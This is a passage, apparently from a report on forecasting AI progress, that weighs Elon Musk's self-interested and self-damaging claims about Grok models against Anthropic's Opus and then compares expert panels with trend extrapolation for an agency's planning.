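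The admission went against Musk's interest, because it could put off customers and investors. If he would make it 30% of the time when Grok 4.8 was worse and 2% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 15, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 50% to 94%. The prediction served his interest, so he might make it 90% of the time when Grok 5 was about to lead and 80% of the time when it wasn't. The ratio would then be about 1.1, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 30% to only 33%.

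Comparing the two statements can't isolate the effect of self-interest, because Musk had seen Grok 4.8's test scores, while Grok 5 wasn't finished. Even with nothing to gain, people usually describe a model they have tested more accurately than one they are still building.

The admission was also less damaging to Musk than it looks. Miranda (2026) reports in *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA* that Musk had confirmed in October that his company's Grok Bot would use Opus 5.5, so praising Opus also advertised part of his own product. In The Information, Peers notes that Musk's AI business rents computing capacity to other firms, which gives it some reason to welcome their success. Admitting a weakness before a launch also lowers expectations and may make the next promise sound more honest.

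Musk's recent missed dates for Grok 4.8 are another reason to give the Grok 5 prediction little weight. In mid-September, the Chinese news report *马斯克放话* (凤凰网, 2026) repeated his claim that the model would finish training that week. Eight weeks later it had only reached reinforcement learning, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* cites a software rewrite as one reason for the delay. Musk's September claim may have referred only to pretraining, which would make the miss smaller. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reported that by December 6 the launch window Musk gave in November had also passed, and the company had published no release date or test scores.

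Musk has also been badly wrong about who would lead. In September 2025 he said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July 2026 he was calling Anthropic the leader in AI and admitting he had been "clearly wrong", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. A forecaster who believed his first statement would have ruled out the company that took the lead less than a year later. Musk knew about Anthropic but undervalued it.

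Self-serving statements can still be useful if they make a claim that others can test. When Musk launched Grok 4.5 in July, his company's first model since it went public, he called it "an Opus-class model", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anyone could check that by running Grok 4.5 and Opus on the same tasks. For the agency with the electricity test, Musk's November admission would be a reason to watch Anthropic more closely than his own company, but it would hardly change the 30%, because that figure covers any developer.

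### Adding experts on adoption and policy

All these calculations include only technical factors, but the agency's plan also depends on whether a lab releases its model, whether governments restrict it and how quickly electricity companies can buy new equipment. Savage and colleagues propose a technology forecasting method that combines the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand adoption and public policy. Each group's judgments inform the other's over several rounds, rather than being averaged once at the end.

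In their pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. That is encouraging, because experts' ranges are often much too narrow. But a wider range isn't necessarily better. A forecast that a capability will arrive between next month and 2090 is almost certainly right, but it is too vague to be useful. Only comparing the forecasts with what eventually happened could show whether the briefings improved them.

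For the agency, the method would probably help more with month 18 than with month 12. A lab engineer may know how close a model is to completing 40 tasks, but an expert on electricity companies is more likely to know that replacement equipment takes ten months to arrive. A specialist in open-weight developers could question the assumed lag. These people also work in different places and make different kinds of mistakes, so their errors should be less correlated than those of five lab employees.

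The agency shouldn't let any panel replace its trend lines, however varied the members are. *Comparing expert elicitation and model based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared forecasts of energy technology costs with actual costs in 2019. Statistical models came closer than panels of experts, and their ranges captured the actual costs more often. But every method, including trend extrapolation, underestimated progress in almost every technology. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts of new health technologies, found that eight of the studies it covered relied on experts alone, although the forecasting literature recommends using more than one method.
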